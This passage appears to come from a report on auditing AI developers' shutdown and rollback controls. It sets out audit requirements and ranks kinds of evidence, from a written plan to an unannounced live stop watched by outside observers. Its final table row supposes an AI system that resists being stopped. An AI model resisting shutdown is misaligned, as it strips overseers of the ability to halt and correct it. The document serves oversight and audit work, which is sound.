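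The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, written for companies that build products on AI models, calls for independent audits of application-level controls at least every 12 months, with records of red-team work by independent specialists. It also calls for audits after significant changes, which will matter more than the yearly schedule for a developer that releases several models a year.

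### What an auditor should ask for

Whatever else the developer offers, the auditor should get the pass criterion, with proof that it was set before the test, and a list of every drill the company planned, including those it failed or called off. The logs should be impossible to alter and go back far enough to show the earliest signs of an incident. The Future of Life Institute's survey has a checkbox for keeping records of internal use for at least 30 days, but in the Hugging Face incident the earliest signs appeared nearly eight weeks before responders began stopping the tests.

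The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback ranks above Z.ai's five ticks, although Z.ai would look better prepared on a simple count of ticks. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 ranks higher still because a customer timed it. A developer can meet the standard in the last row for a single internal system by stopping it unannounced, with proper observation, and without switching off its public service.

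| Evidence | What to ask for | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A written plan | The current version and the one before it, the list of routes and stop controls, and the sheet of decision rights | Whether anyone follows it or any control works |
| 2. A statement that the company has tested its controls | Dates, routes, model versions and the name of the executive who vouches for it | Everything the company chose to leave out |
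| 3. Records of a tabletop exercise | The scenario, the times, who took part, and proof of each repair | Every technical step |
| 4. Records of a parallel test | Logs from the copy, and how many planted survivors the searchers found | Live permissions, full load and partners |
| 5. Records of a real stop or rollback | A timeline from the earliest warning, with times from customers or partners | Whether it would work for another fault or a newer model |
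| 6. An announced live stop | The criterion set beforehand, a full register of agents, and the cloud partner's own logs | How staff respond when nobody has warned them |
| 7. An announced live stop that outsiders watched | The observers' own measurements, and their right to publish the result | The same, though the company can no longer mark its own work |
| 8. An unannounced live stop that outsiders watched | All of the above, with the date and system chosen by the observers, complete logs, and a successful retest of every fault | Whether monitoring would notice a real problem, and whether the controls would hold against a system that resists |
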